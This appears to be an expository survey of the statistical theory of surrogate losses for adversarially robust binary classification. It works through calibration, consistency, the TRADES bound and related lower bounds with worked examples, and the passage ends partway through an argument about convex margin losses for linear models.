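# Consistency and calibration of surrogate losses for adversarially robust classification

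## Surrogate losses, consistency and the adversarial error

A surrogate loss is a function that a learning algorithm minimizes in place of the error its users care about. Classification needs one because the error rate counts mistakes, and a small change in a model's parameters usually leaves every prediction unchanged. The error rate therefore has no useful slope, and minimizing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently. Logistic regression, support vector machines, boosting and neural networks all minimize something more tractable. For ordinary two-class problems, statisticians had largely settled by 2007 whether minimizing a surrogate also minimizes the error rate.

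Work published in 2013 showed that imperceptible changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic sign that a network misreads because of a small sticker. A classifier is adversarially robust if its answer stays correct when an adversary moves the input by a small bounded amount. The usual way to train for this, adversarial training, minimizes a surrogate loss at the worst point near each training example. Much of the ordinary theory of surrogate losses fails in this setting, and understanding where it fails requires knowing that theory first.

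### Scores, margins and conditional risk

In binary classification each input x has a label y, either +1 or −1. The learner picks a real-valued function f, whose value f(x) is the score of x, and predicts +1 where the score is positive and −1 elsewhere. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its expected value R(f) is the probability of error, and the smallest value R* that any measurable function can reach is the Bayes risk. ("Measurable" excludes only functions too irregular for probabilities to make sense.)

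The product t = y f(x) is the margin: positive when the prediction is right, and large when it is right by a long way. A margin loss φ depends on this product alone. The surrogate risk R_φ(f) is the expected value of φ(y f(x)), and R*_φ is its smallest possible value. These are the losses that recur in the literature:

| Loss | φ(t) | Convex | Where it occurs, or its shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max{0, 1 − t} | yes | support vector machines |
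| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−t)) | yes | logistic regression |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | yes | the boosting algorithm AdaBoost |
| Ramp | min{1, max{0, (1 − t)/2}} | no | falls from 1 at t = −1 to 0 at t = 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^t) | no | a smooth step centred on t = 0 |
| ρ-margin | min{1, max{0, 1 − t/ρ}} | no | falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = ρ |

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) separates three sources of error in a trained classifier: the finite sample, the limited set of functions the learner searches, and the use of φ instead of the 0-1 loss. Consistency theory studies only the third, so it uses expectations over the whole population and at first lets f be any measurable function.

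The main tool is the conditional risk. Write η(x) for the probability that the label at x is +1. If the score there is α, the expected surrogate loss at that input is

C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α),

with infimum C*_φ(η) over all α. The surrogate risk R_φ(f) is the average of C_φ(η(x), f(x)) over the inputs. The score f(x) enters this average only in the term for x itself, so one can find the best function by choosing the best score at each input separately, and R*_φ is simply the average of C*_φ(η(x)). *Surrogate Loss Functions*, a chapter of Steinwart and Christmann's textbook *Support Vector Machines*, proves this as a lemma. The only delicate step is to check that scores chosen one at a time still fit together into a measurable function.

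The conditional risk of the 0-1 loss is 1 − η for a positive score and η otherwise. Its minimum is therefore min{η, 1 − η}, and a score with the wrong sign adds |2η − 1| to that. At η = 1/2, both signs give the same risk.

### The logistic loss at one input

Take an input whose label is +1 with probability 0.6. Under the logistic loss a score of α has conditional risk

C_φ(0.6, α) = 0.6 log(1 + e^(−α)) + 0.4 log(1 + e^α).

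The derivative in α is (0.4e^α − 0.6)/(1 + e^α), which is zero when e^α = 1.5. The best score is therefore log 1.5, about 0.405. This matches the general minimizer log(η/(1 − η)) in the ETH Zurich note *Population minimizers of different loss functions*.

The best score is positive, so it gives the more likely label. Its conditional risk is about 0.6730, while a score of 0 has a conditional risk of log 2, or about 0.6931. Negative scores have even higher risk because the curve is convex and rises to the left of its minimum. Any score whose conditional risk is within 0.0201 of the minimum must therefore have the right sign, which is the only property of the score that affects the ordinary error.

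An overconfident score of α = 3 raises the conditional risk to about 1.25, because the 40 percent of labels that are negative now incur a large loss. As η approaches 1/2, the best logistic score shrinks toward 0, whereas the best hinge score stays at 1 for every η strictly between 1/2 and 1. Convex losses fail at scores near zero once an adversary can move the input, although such scores do no harm in ordinary classification.

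### The 2006 theorem and the ψ-transform

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe turned the comparison in that example into a definition. Let C⁻_φ(η) be the smallest conditional risk over scores that have the wrong sign or equal 0. A margin loss φ is calibrated for the 0-1 loss if C⁻_φ(η) > C*_φ(η) for every η other than 1/2. This is different from the calibration of probability forecasts, which means that the forecasts match observed frequencies. The definition is easy to check for a convex φ, which is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

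One direction has a short proof. Suppose φ is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0. The slope of the conditional risk at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative when η > 1/2. A small positive score therefore lowers the risk, and by convexity no negative score can do as well. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all satisfy the condition on φ′(0). The hinge loss has a kink at t = 1, but the condition only requires differentiability at 0.

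A convex surrogate with a kink at 0 can fail to be calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2t) for t ≤ 0 and e^(−t) for t > 0. This loss is strictly convex and decreasing, but for every η between 1/3 and 2/3 the best score is exactly 0, so the minimizer doesn't show which label is more likely.

Calibration does not require convexity. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a sigmoid loss is calibrated even though, when η ≠ 1/2, its conditional risk approaches its infimum only as the score goes to infinity. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a test that covers both convex and non-convex losses. A continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to 0 for large margins is consistent for the ordinary 0-1 loss exactly when C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for all η ≠ 1/2. This means that whenever one label is more likely than the other,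 some score must have a lower conditional risk than a score of zero. All six losses in the table satisfy this condition.

So far the theory only promises that the sign comes out right in the limit. To know how small the surrogate excess risk must be before the error is acceptable, one needs the ψ-transform. Fix a number θ between 0 and 1 and consider an input with η = (1 + θ)/2, where a wrong sign adds θ to the ordinary error. The least that a wrong sign can add to the surrogate risk at such an input is

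C⁻_φ((1 + θ)/2) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2).

The function ψ is the largest convex function of θ that never exceeds this difference. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for every distribution and every measurable f,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

Their proof works input by input. The excess error on the left is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over the inputs where f has the wrong sign. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality shows that ψ of this average is at most the average of ψ(|2η(x) − 1|) over the same inputs. At each of these inputs, ψ(|2η(x) − 1|) is at most the amount by which the conditional surrogate risk exceeds its minimum, and averaging those amounts gives the right-hand side. No better function of this kind exists, because for any θ one can construct a distribution and a classifier whose excess error is θ and whose surrogate excess risk is arbitrarily close to ψ(θ).

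For a convex calibrated loss, the formula simplifies to ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2), because 0 has the lowest conditional risk among scores without the correct sign. The hinge loss gives ψ(θ) = θ, so excess error never exceeds excess hinge risk. The exponential loss gives ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

For the logistic loss ψ(0.2) is the 0.0201 of the worked example, and in general ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, which rearranges to

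R(f) − R* ≤ √(2(R_φ(f) − R*_φ)).

This is much weaker than the hinge guarantee. An excess logistic risk of 0.02 guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.2, and lowering that bound to 0.02 requires reducing the excess logistic risk a hundredfold, to 0.0002. Frank cites a 2021 result of Frongillo and Waggoner that convex losses achieve a square-root rate at best if, like the logistic loss, they are Lipschitz and locally strictly convex, while consistent piecewise linear losses such as the hinge achieve a linear rate.

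### Consistency and calibration

Consistency and calibration are separate properties, and much of the later trouble came from conflating them. Consistency concerns whole functions. A surrogate φ is consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence of functions f₁, f₂, …, R_φ(f_n) → R*_φ implies R(f_n) → R*. Practitioners want this property because driving the surrogate risk to its minimum then also drives the error to its minimum.

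Calibration concerns a single input. In 2007, Ingo Steinwart introduced the calibration function, which measures calibration for any target loss and any surrogate. For r > 0 and a label probability η, let δ(r, η) be the smallest surrogate excess, C_φ(η, α) − C*_φ(η), among all scores α whose target conditional risk is at least r above its minimum. If no such score exists, δ(r, η) is infinite. So if the surrogate excess at an input is below δ(r, η), the target excess there is below r. The surrogate is calibrated if δ(r, η) is positive for every r > 0 and every η. It is uniformly calibrated if, for each r > 0, the infimum of δ(r, η) over all η is positive.

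With the 0-1 loss as target and the logistic loss as surrogate, δ(r, 0.6) equals 0.0201 for every r up to 0.2. Beyond 0.2 it is infinite, because at η = 0.6 the worst score adds only 0.2 to the error. *Surrogate Loss Functions* gives the corresponding values as |2η − 1| for the hinge loss and (2η − 1)² for the least squares loss (1 − t)². An excess error of r is possible only where |2η − 1| ≥ r, so the infimum over η is r for the hinge loss and r² for least squares. For a convex calibrated margin loss, this infimum is the function ψ.

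For the ordinary 0-1 loss over all measurable functions, calibration and consistency are equivalent. Bartlett and colleagues proved this for margin losses, and *Surrogate Loss Functions* extends it to any bounded target loss. To see why calibration implies consistency, suppose the surrogate excess risk of a sequence f₁, f₂, … tends to 0. This risk is the average of a non-negative excess at each input, so along a subsequence the excess tends to 0 at almost every input. By calibration, the target excess also tends to 0 at those inputs, and because the target loss is bounded, so does its average.

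Conversely, if calibration fails at some η, consider a distribution concentrated on a single input with label probability η. Some sequence of scores then has surrogate risk approaching its minimum while the error stays above its own minimum, so consistency fails too.

The equivalence has limits that the first papers on robustness did not always take into account. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama note in the corrigendum to their *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that calibration may not be enough for consistency when the learner can choose only from a restricted set of functions. One then also needs a condition that Steinwart named minimizability, which roughly means that a single function in the set comes close to the best conditional risk at almost all inputs at once. The condition holds automatically when every measurable function is available and the loss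 depends only on the score at x, because nothing then links the score at one input to the score at another.

### What the adversary changes

Let ε be the perturbation radius, the largest distance by which the adversary may move an input. The adversarial 0-1 loss of f at (x, y) is 1 if f predicts a label other than y at some point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise. The adversarial risk is the expected value of this loss. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary probability of error. For positive ε it also includes correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary. Distance can be measured in any norm; Awasthi et al. and Bao et al. both use the Euclidean norm.

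The supremum-based surrogate replaces the 0-1 loss by a margin loss and keeps the worst case:

sup φ(y f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Its expected value is the adversarial surrogate risk, which adversarial training tries to minimize. Every loss in the table is non-increasing, so the worst point for such a loss is the one with the smallest margin. If the label is +1, that is where f is lowest in the ball around x, and if the label is −1, it is where f is highest. With m(x) for the infimum of f over the ball and M(x) for the supremum, the conditional risk at x becomes

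η(x)φ(m(x)) + (1 − η(x))φ(−M(x)).

In the ordinary problem, this expression depends on one number, the score at x, which can be chosen freely. In the adversarial problem it depends on two, m and M, which cannot be chosen independently for each x because the balls around nearby inputs overlap and the same values of f determine m and M for all of them. Awasthi and colleagues give this as the reason that the ordinary results and their proof techniques do not establish consistency in the adversarial setting.

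For example, let the inputs be real numbers and let ε = 1. Half the data are at x = 0 with label +1, and the other half are at x = 1.5 with label −1. A classifier that predicts +1 up to 0.75 and −1 beyond it has zero error without an adversary, but its adversarial risk is 1 because the adversary can move either point across the threshold.

No classifier has adversarial risk below 1/2 in this example. The balls around the two inputs are [−1, 1] and [0.5, 2.5], and to be correct on both, f would have to be both positive and non-positive between 0.5 and 1. At least one input therefore incurs a loss of 1. The constant prediction +1 attains a risk of 1/2, so this is the minimum. Taken separately, however, each input has a minimal adversarial conditional risk of 0, because f can have the right sign on the whole ball around it. The average of these separate minima is 0, which is below the true minimum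 of 1/2, so minimizability fails even though every measurable function is available.

The surrogate behaves the same way. Let s be the score at 0.75, a point in both balls. The supremum-based logistic loss is at least log(1 + e^(−s)) for the positive point and at least log(1 + e^s) for the negative one. By convexity, the average of the two losses is at least log 2, which the function that is 0 everywhere attains. If one could treat the inputs separately, the infimum would again be 0.

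An adversarial Bayes classifier is one that minimizes the adversarial risk over all measurable classifiers. In the ordinary problem, the Bayes classifier is the sign of η(x) − 1/2. No such formula is available for the adversarial problem, and even the existence of a minimizer requires a proof, which later work provided. The two-point case has many minimizers, including both constant classifiers and any rule that predicts +1 up to some cut between 1 and 2.5 and −1 beyond it. Such a rule is correct on the whole ball around 0, but an adversary can make it misclassify the point at 1.5.

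### Hypothesis classes and low noise

In practice, a learner searches a hypothesis class H rather than all measurable functions. H can be, for example, the linear models w · x with ‖w‖ = 1, or the neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (max{0, z} for an input z). The definitions carry over with H replacing the set of all measurable functions. Excess risk is measured against the best function in H, the minimal conditional risk at x is the smallest that any function in H achieves there, and the two properties become H-consistency and H-calibration.

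The choice of hypothesis class can change which loss performs better. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, recounts 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which some losses that were consistent for the class in use, but not over all measurable functions, performed significantly better than a loss that was consistent over all measurable functions. A restricted class also links the scores at different inputs, even without an adversary. For example, raising a linear model's score at one input also changes its score at others. In the robust problem with a restricted class, both the class and the adversary link inputs in this way, and a proof of consistency has to account for both.

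Many of the positive results for convex losses depend on an assumption about the data. The Massart condition, named after work by Massart and Nédélec (2006), holds with constant c > 0 if |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ c at almost every input. Labels may be noisy, but their probabilities must be bounded away from 1/2. Related but weaker conditions, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, allow values of η(x) near 1/2 but limit how often they occur.

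In ordinary classification the Massart condition turns every calibrated surrogate into one with a linear guarantee. Frank states it as

R(f) − R* ≤ (R_φ(f) − R*_φ) / (φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − c)).

For the logistic loss with c = 0.1, the denominator is again 0.0201, so the excess error is at most about 50 times the excess logistic risk. Despite the large factor, this linear bound is tighter than the general square-root bound when the excess logistic risk is small. At an excess logistic risk of 0.0001, the linear bound limits the excess error to 0.005, while the general bound limits it to 0.014.

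In the robust problem, it matters whether the condition describes the original or the perturbed data. Before perturbation, the two-point distribution satisfies the condition with the largest possible constant, c = 1/2, because neither input has label noise. But an adversary with ε = 1 can move both points to 0.75, where the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

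## 2019: The TRADES bound and the first negative result

An adversary who can only move inputs can add to a classifier's errors only by moving a correctly classified input to a nearby point that the classifier gets wrong. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived a bound from this observation and used it to develop a training method called TRADES (short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization"). The bound is correct, but it doesn't make TRADES consistent, because it compares the adversarial risk with a value that may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

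### Splitting the adversarial risk

Write R_adv(f) for the adversarial risk of f and R(f) for its ordinary error, which Zhang and colleagues call the natural error. Their boundary error R_bdy(f) is the probability that f has the right sign at X but has the opposite sign, or the value 0, somewhere within ε of X. Then

R_adv(f) = R(f) + R_bdy(f).

To see this, take a pair (x, y) that incurs an adversarial loss, so that y f(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ in the ball around x. If y f(x) ≤ 0 as well, the pair counts toward R(f). If y f(x) > 0, then f(x) and f(x′) do not share a sign, and the pair counts toward R_bdy(f). No pair falls under both cases, so the probabilities add up. (Zhang and colleagues treat a score of exactly 0 as an error for either label, a slightly stricter convention than predicting −1 there.)

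Reducing one term can increase the other. In a toy example from the paper, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of length ε. The Bayes classifier has no ordinary error, but its boundary error is 1 because every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label. The constant prediction +1 has an ordinary error of 1/2 and no boundary error, so its adversarial risk is 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

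### The upper bound

Zhang and colleagues bound R_adv(f) − R*, the amount by which the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes risk. The ψ-transform of the 2006 theory already controls the first part of the split. For a calibrated loss, ψ is strictly increasing and therefore has an inverse, so R(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ). Adding the boundary error to both sides gives

R_adv(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + R_bdy(f).

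The boundary error is still a probability, with no useful slope, so it needs a surrogate of its own. First drop the requirement that f be right at X, which can only enlarge the event. What remains is the event that f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0 for some X′ in the ball. Dividing the product by a positive number λ does not change its sign. Finally, replace the indicator of the event by φ, which is at least 1 wherever its argument is negative or zero. The result is

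R_adv(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[max φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ)],

where the maximum runs over all X′ within ε of X. The inequality holds for every distribution, every measurable f and every λ > 0.

The theorem as stated requires φ(0) ≥ 1, but the last step of the proof also requires φ(t) ≥ 1 for negative t. Any non-increasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1 satisfies both conditions. The logistic loss with natural logarithms does not, because it equals about 0.69 at zero. Zhang and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which raise that value to 1.

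In the second term, f(X) replaces the label. The term is small if the score keeps its sign throughout the ball and the products f(X)f(X′) are large compared with λ. It is at least 1 at any input where the score changes sign within the ball, and it is also large where the score is close to zero without changing sign. Because the term does not involve Y, one can estimate it from unlabelled data.

### What "tight" means here

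The abstract describes this as the tightest possible upper bound that holds uniformly over all distributions and predictors. The supporting theorem covers non-negative calibrated losses that tend to 0 for large margins. For every θ between 0 and 1 and every ξ > 0, there are a distribution, a function f and a λ such that R_adv(f) − R* = θ and the surrogate excess risk is at most ψ(θ − T) + ξ, where T is the second term of the bound. Rearranging the upper bound shows that this excess risk is also at least ψ(θ − T), so the inequality is almost an equality for this f.

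The proof's construction is less general than the theorem's wording suggests. It uses two inputs at which +1 is the likelier label, and a function that is negative everywhere. In a simplified version, suppose every input has η = 0.6, f is −0.001 everywhere, and λ is 10⁻⁸. The function f has the wrong sign at every input, so its excess error is 0.2. Its sign never changes, so the boundary error is 0, and f(X)f(X′)/λ is 100, which makes T negligible. The excess base-2 logistic risk is 0.0292, slightly above ψ(0.2) = 0.0290.

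All the excess in this construction is ordinary error, so the theorem shows that ψ⁻¹ in the first term cannot be replaced by anything smaller. Bartlett and colleagues had already proved this for ordinary classification. The theorem does not show that T is close to the boundary error of a function that does change sign near the data.

To estimate the gap between the two sides of the bound in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the hinge loss to tell handwritten ones from threes in the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.1. For four values of λ between 2 and 5, the estimated gap was 0.0059 to 0.0068. They call these differences very small, and in absolute terms they are, but the left-hand side was itself only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the right-hand side was about twice as large.

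### From the bound to a training method

The bound suggests minimizing its right-hand side. For two classes, TRADES minimizes

E[φ(f(X)Y) + max φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ)].

The first term rewards accuracy on unperturbed data, and the second keeps the decision boundary away from those data. Zhang and colleagues drop the inverse ψ-transform for ease of implementation and rely on λ to compensate approximately. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity, so the objective differs from the bound only by the constant R*_φ, which does not affect the minimizer. For the logistic loss, the objective differs from the bound by more than a constant.

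Adversarial training compares the perturbed score with the label, whereas TRADES compares it with the unperturbed score. The supremum-based surrogate is also an upper bound on the adversarial risk when φ is at least 1 for non-positive margins. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the bound may be loose in complex problems and may not capture the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

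With several classes, the network outputs a vector p(x) of class probabilities. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, replaces φ in the first term. The second becomes a divergence between two predicted distributions, so that the objective is

E[−log p_Y(X) + (1/λ) max KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′))].

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes k of p_k log(p_k/q_k), which is zero when p = q. The trade-off parameter is now outside the loss, as a weight 1/λ. Later papers often write the weight as λ, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) does. The 2019 paper states its formula for a general multiclass loss and uses cross-entropy in both places. Cross-entropy between p(X) and p(X′) exceeds the divergence by the entropy of p(X), which doesn't depend on X′, so the adversary's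 best choice of X′ is the same for both.

During training, the algorithm starts each X′ at X plus a tiny random offset, because the divergence has zero gradient at X. It then takes several gradient steps to increase the divergence, projecting X′ back into the ball after each step, and uses the final X′ to update the network's parameters.

Only the split into ordinary error and boundary error carries over unchanged to the multiclass case. With any number of classes, an input that incurs an adversarial loss is either misclassified already or classified correctly but has a misclassified neighbour. The bound does not carry over, and Zhang and colleagues describe the multiclass extension as a heuristic. Even with two classes, the divergence fails to bound the boundary error. Suppose the network gives the classes probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 at X, and 0.499 and 0.501 at X′. The prediction has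 flipped, so a valid surrogate for the boundary error would have to be at least 1, but the divergence is about 0.000008.

According to *THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training with a two-headed network, the relaxation also becomes "extremely pathological" on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet, because the divergence sums over so many classes with near-zero probability that they dominate the objective.

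### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They allowed the adversary to change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then attacked the network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a search method that TRADES also uses in training.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
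|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the last figure only to 56.43%. In separate experiments with a smaller network, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy without attack from 91.3% to 81.7%. A TRADES entry also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had roughly 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers had to move an image 11.41% further to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

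The TRADES results were strong for 2019, but they are weak evidence for the theory. They come from the multiclass heuristic, which has no bound to support it, and accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation. Early stopping also accounted for part of the advantage over adversarial training. The notes to the *robust overfitting* code release report that adversarial training with early stopping performs on par with TRADES or slightly better, and that the published TRADES results also depended on early stopping. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) raised further doubt about the robustness measured for TRADES.

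### The benchmark in the bound

Consistency requires the adversarial risk to approach its minimum, R*_adv, but the TRADES bound compares it with R*. In the earlier example of two noiseless points, 0 and 1.5 with ε = 1, R* is 0 but R*_adv is 1/2. The same holds for any two equally likely points with opposite labels at distance at most 2ε, because their midpoint belongs to both balls. In these cases, the left-hand side of the bound is at least 1/2 for every f, so the right-hand side is too, regardless of the loss, the value of λ or the amount of training.

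The same argument works for whole datasets. When the two classes are equally frequent, each positive input can be paired with a negative one. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair whose inputs are within 2ε of each other, so the pairing with the most such pairs gives the best lower bound on the adversarial risk. Finding that pairing is an optimal transport problem, where the goal is to turn one distribution into another at the least total cost. Bhagoji (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that this transport cost exactly determines the minimum adversarial risk when the learner may use any classifier, and gives a lower bound when the hypothesis class is restricted.

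Even if the right-hand side has a floor, minimizing it may still minimize the adversarial risk. It does for the two noiseless points with the hinge loss. Let f take a large value a at 0, the value λ/a on the rest of [−1, 1], and −1 elsewhere. The right-hand side is then (1 + 1/a)/2, which approaches 1/2 as a grows. Because R* = 0, the right-hand side is never below the adversarial risk, so any function that brings it near 1/2 must be nearly optimal.

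Add some label noise and the method can fail. Keep the inputs 0 and 1.5, but let the label be +1 with probability 0.75 at the first and 0.25 at the second. Whatever a classifier predicts at the midpoint, its adversarial risk is at least (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 1/2, and a constant prediction attains this. Now take the hinge loss with λ = 25 and let f_n be

- 1 to the left of 0.5
- 1/n from 0.5 up to 0.75
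- −1/n from 0.75 to 1
- −1 to the right of 1.

For f_n, the first term of the TRADES objective is 0.5, the smallest possible hinge risk, and the second is 1 + 1/(25n). Checking the possible signs and sizes of the scores at 0, 0.75 and 1.5 shows that no function brings the objective below 1.5, so f_n approaches the infimum. But f_n changes sign inside both balls for every n, so its adversarial risk stays at 1, twice the minimum. This happens because, with λ = 25, a constant score must reach 5 before the second term vanishes. Under noisy labels, scores that large add more to the hinge risk than they remove from the second term.

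Since the hinge objective is the bound plus a constant, this failure applies to the bound as well as to the simplified objective. A smaller λ penalizes sign changes more heavily, so λ sets how much the learner prioritizes robustness, as Zhang and colleagues intended. This is a different aim from minimizing the adversarial risk.

If instead the labels are noiseless and the classes lie more than 2ε apart, R*_adv and R* are both 0. The right-hand side can then go to 0, and if it does, so does the adversarial risk. Separating ones from threes seems close to this case, since its adversarial error was below 1%.

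### A lower bound for proper losses

The other early result concerns how large the surrogate risk must remain under attack. *Monge blunts Bayes* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2018; presented at ICML 2019) studies proper losses. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if forecasting π minimizes the expected loss when the label is +1 with probability π. A link function turns a forecast into a real-valued score. The canonical link is the negative derivative of the minimal expected loss with respect to π. For the log loss, this link is the log-odds, and the resulting canonical proper loss is the logistic loss.

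The adversary has a set A of maps from inputs to inputs and may apply the most harmful map to each labelled example. In the usual setting, A contains every map that moves no input by more than ε. The baseline is ℓ°, the loss from always forecasting 1/2, which is log 2 for the logistic loss. Cranko and colleagues say that the adversary defeats the learner's hypothesis class H, up to a tolerance τ, if every function in H has an expected loss of at least (1 − τ)ℓ° under attack.

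Their main theorem covers every twice-differentiable proper loss, provided the relevant averages exist. For the logistic loss it says that the smallest adversarial surrogate risk in H is at least

log 2 − ½ min β_a, or 0 if that is negative,

with the minimum over the maps a in A. Here β_a is the largest average of Y h(a(X)) that any h in H achieves after the adversary has applied a. The proof for this loss is short. The curve log(1 + e^(−t)) lies above its tangent at 0, which is log 2 − t/2. Put t = Y h(a(X)) and take averages.

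In the example of two noiseless points, the map that sends both inputs to 0.75 makes every h give them the same score. The average of Y h(a(X)) is then 0 for every h, so β_a = 0 and the theorem gives log 2, which is the true minimum.

The result depends on whether the adversary has a map with small β_a. If H contains all measurable functions, scaling up h makes β_a infinite unless the mapped inputs contain no information about the label. The theorem is more informative for constrained classes, and Cranko and colleagues work out the case of Lipschitz functions, whose values at two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. For these functions, the adversary only has to make the optimal transport distance W between the two classes small, where W is the smallest average distance between paired positive and negative inputs after the attack. If the classes are equally frequent,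 the logistic risk is at least log 2 − KW/4. For canonical losses, the map that minimizes β_a does not depend on the loss, so an adversary can choose it without knowing which canonical loss the learner uses.

Cranko and colleagues also tried such an adversary on 200 scanned digits, again ones and threes. Logistic regression had a log loss of 0.03 on clean data. The loss rose to 0.74 against the strongest adversary they tested, and to 0.96 when they trained the model on the attacked digits as well. Training against the weakest adversary, however, slightly lowered the loss on clean digits.

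These theorems are conditional on the adversary's maps, and they bound the surrogate risk without comparing it with the adversarial 0-1 risk. Bao and colleagues later described the paper as showing that no canonical proper loss can minimize the adversarial 0-1 loss, which is stronger than what the theorems prove. A large minimum surrogate risk is not by itself evidence of inconsistency, because with the two noiseless points the best adversarial 0-1 risk is large too. The tangent bound is also not sharp in general. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) noted that there was still little work on computing sharp bounds for losses other than the 0-1 loss.

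Proving inconsistency requires a sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum while their adversarial 0-1 risk does not. For the two noiseless points, one such sequence is f_n(x) = 1/n for x < 0.75 and −1/n for x ≥ 0.75. The adversarial logistic risk of f_n is log(1 + e^(1/n)), which tends to the minimum, log 2. But the adversary can flip the prediction at both points for every n, so the adversarial 0-1 risk stays at 1, while its minimum is 1/2. Cranko and colleagues did not make this argument. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) later proved that no convex margin loss is consistent for all distributions.

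## 2020 to 2021: Which losses are calibrated for linear models and small networks

The earlier counterexamples used the hinge and logistic losses, both convex. In 2020 Bao and colleagues asked whether any convex loss could do better, starting with linear models. They studied calibration because it is easier to check than consistency. Their paper, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory, used a wrong definition of calibration, and they replaced the paper with a complete rewrite in May 2021. The rewrite also withdrew their claim that calibration implies consistency in this setting, because Awasthi and colleagues had refuted it. The theorems below are the corrected versions.

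### For linear models, the adversary shifts the loss by ε

The hypothesis class contains the functions f(x) = w · x with ‖w‖ = 1, and the inputs lie in the unit ball. Since w has unit norm, the score f(x) is the signed distance of x from the decision boundary. In this section, a score of 0 counts as an error for either label.

Take an input with label +1. Moving it by Δ changes its score by w · Δ, which is never below −‖Δ‖. The adversary can therefore lower the score by at most ε, and achieves this by moving straight toward the boundary, with Δ = −εw. The score can reach 0 or less exactly when w · x ≤ ε. The argument for the label −1 is the mirror image, so the adversarial 0-1 loss is

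1 if y f(x) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

This is the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted right by ε. The result is the same if the adversary must keep the input inside the unit ball, because a move that stops at the decision boundary never increases the input's norm.

The supremum-based surrogate simplifies in the same way. The smallest margin in the ball around x is y f(x) − ε, so for a non-increasing φ the surrogate equals φ(y f(x) − ε). For example, adversarial training of a unit-norm linear model with the hinge loss is ordinary training with the loss max{0, 1 + ε − t}, where t = y f(x). Shifting φ preserves convexity, so any theorem about all convex margin losses also covers the supremum-based convex losses for this class.

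The identity depends on the slope of f. A function that changes by more than one unit per unit of distance can be well above ε at x and still change sign within the ball.

### What calibration requires at one input

In two or more dimensions, the score of a fixed x can take any value from −‖x‖ to ‖x‖ as w varies. Every boundary in this class goes through the origin, so if ‖x‖ ≤ ε, the boundary passes within ε of x. The adversary then succeeds for every model and label, so such inputs impose no condition on the surrogate.

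Now suppose ‖x‖ > ε, and let the label be +1 with probability η. The adversarial conditional risk of a score α is

- 1 − η if α > ε
- η if α < −ε
- 1 if −ε ≤ α ≤ ε.

Scores in the middle band are the worst possible because the adversary can make the classifier wrong for either label. When η = 1/2, a score inside the band has risk 1 and a score outside it has risk 1/2. The surrogate must therefore favour scores outside the band, even though neither label is more likely. In ordinary classification, an input with η = 1/2 places no requirement on the surrogate.

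A continuous margin loss φ is calibrated if and only if it meets two conditions at every input with ‖x‖ > ε. When η = 1/2, the lowest conditional surrogate risk over scores inside the band must be strictly higher than the lowest over all attainable scores. When η > 1/2, the lowest risk over scores of at most ε, including those with the wrong sign, must be strictly higher than the lowest over all attainable scores. The case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry.

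### Why every convex margin loss fails

At η = 1/2 the conditional surrogate risk is half the sum

S(α) = φ(α) + φ(−α).

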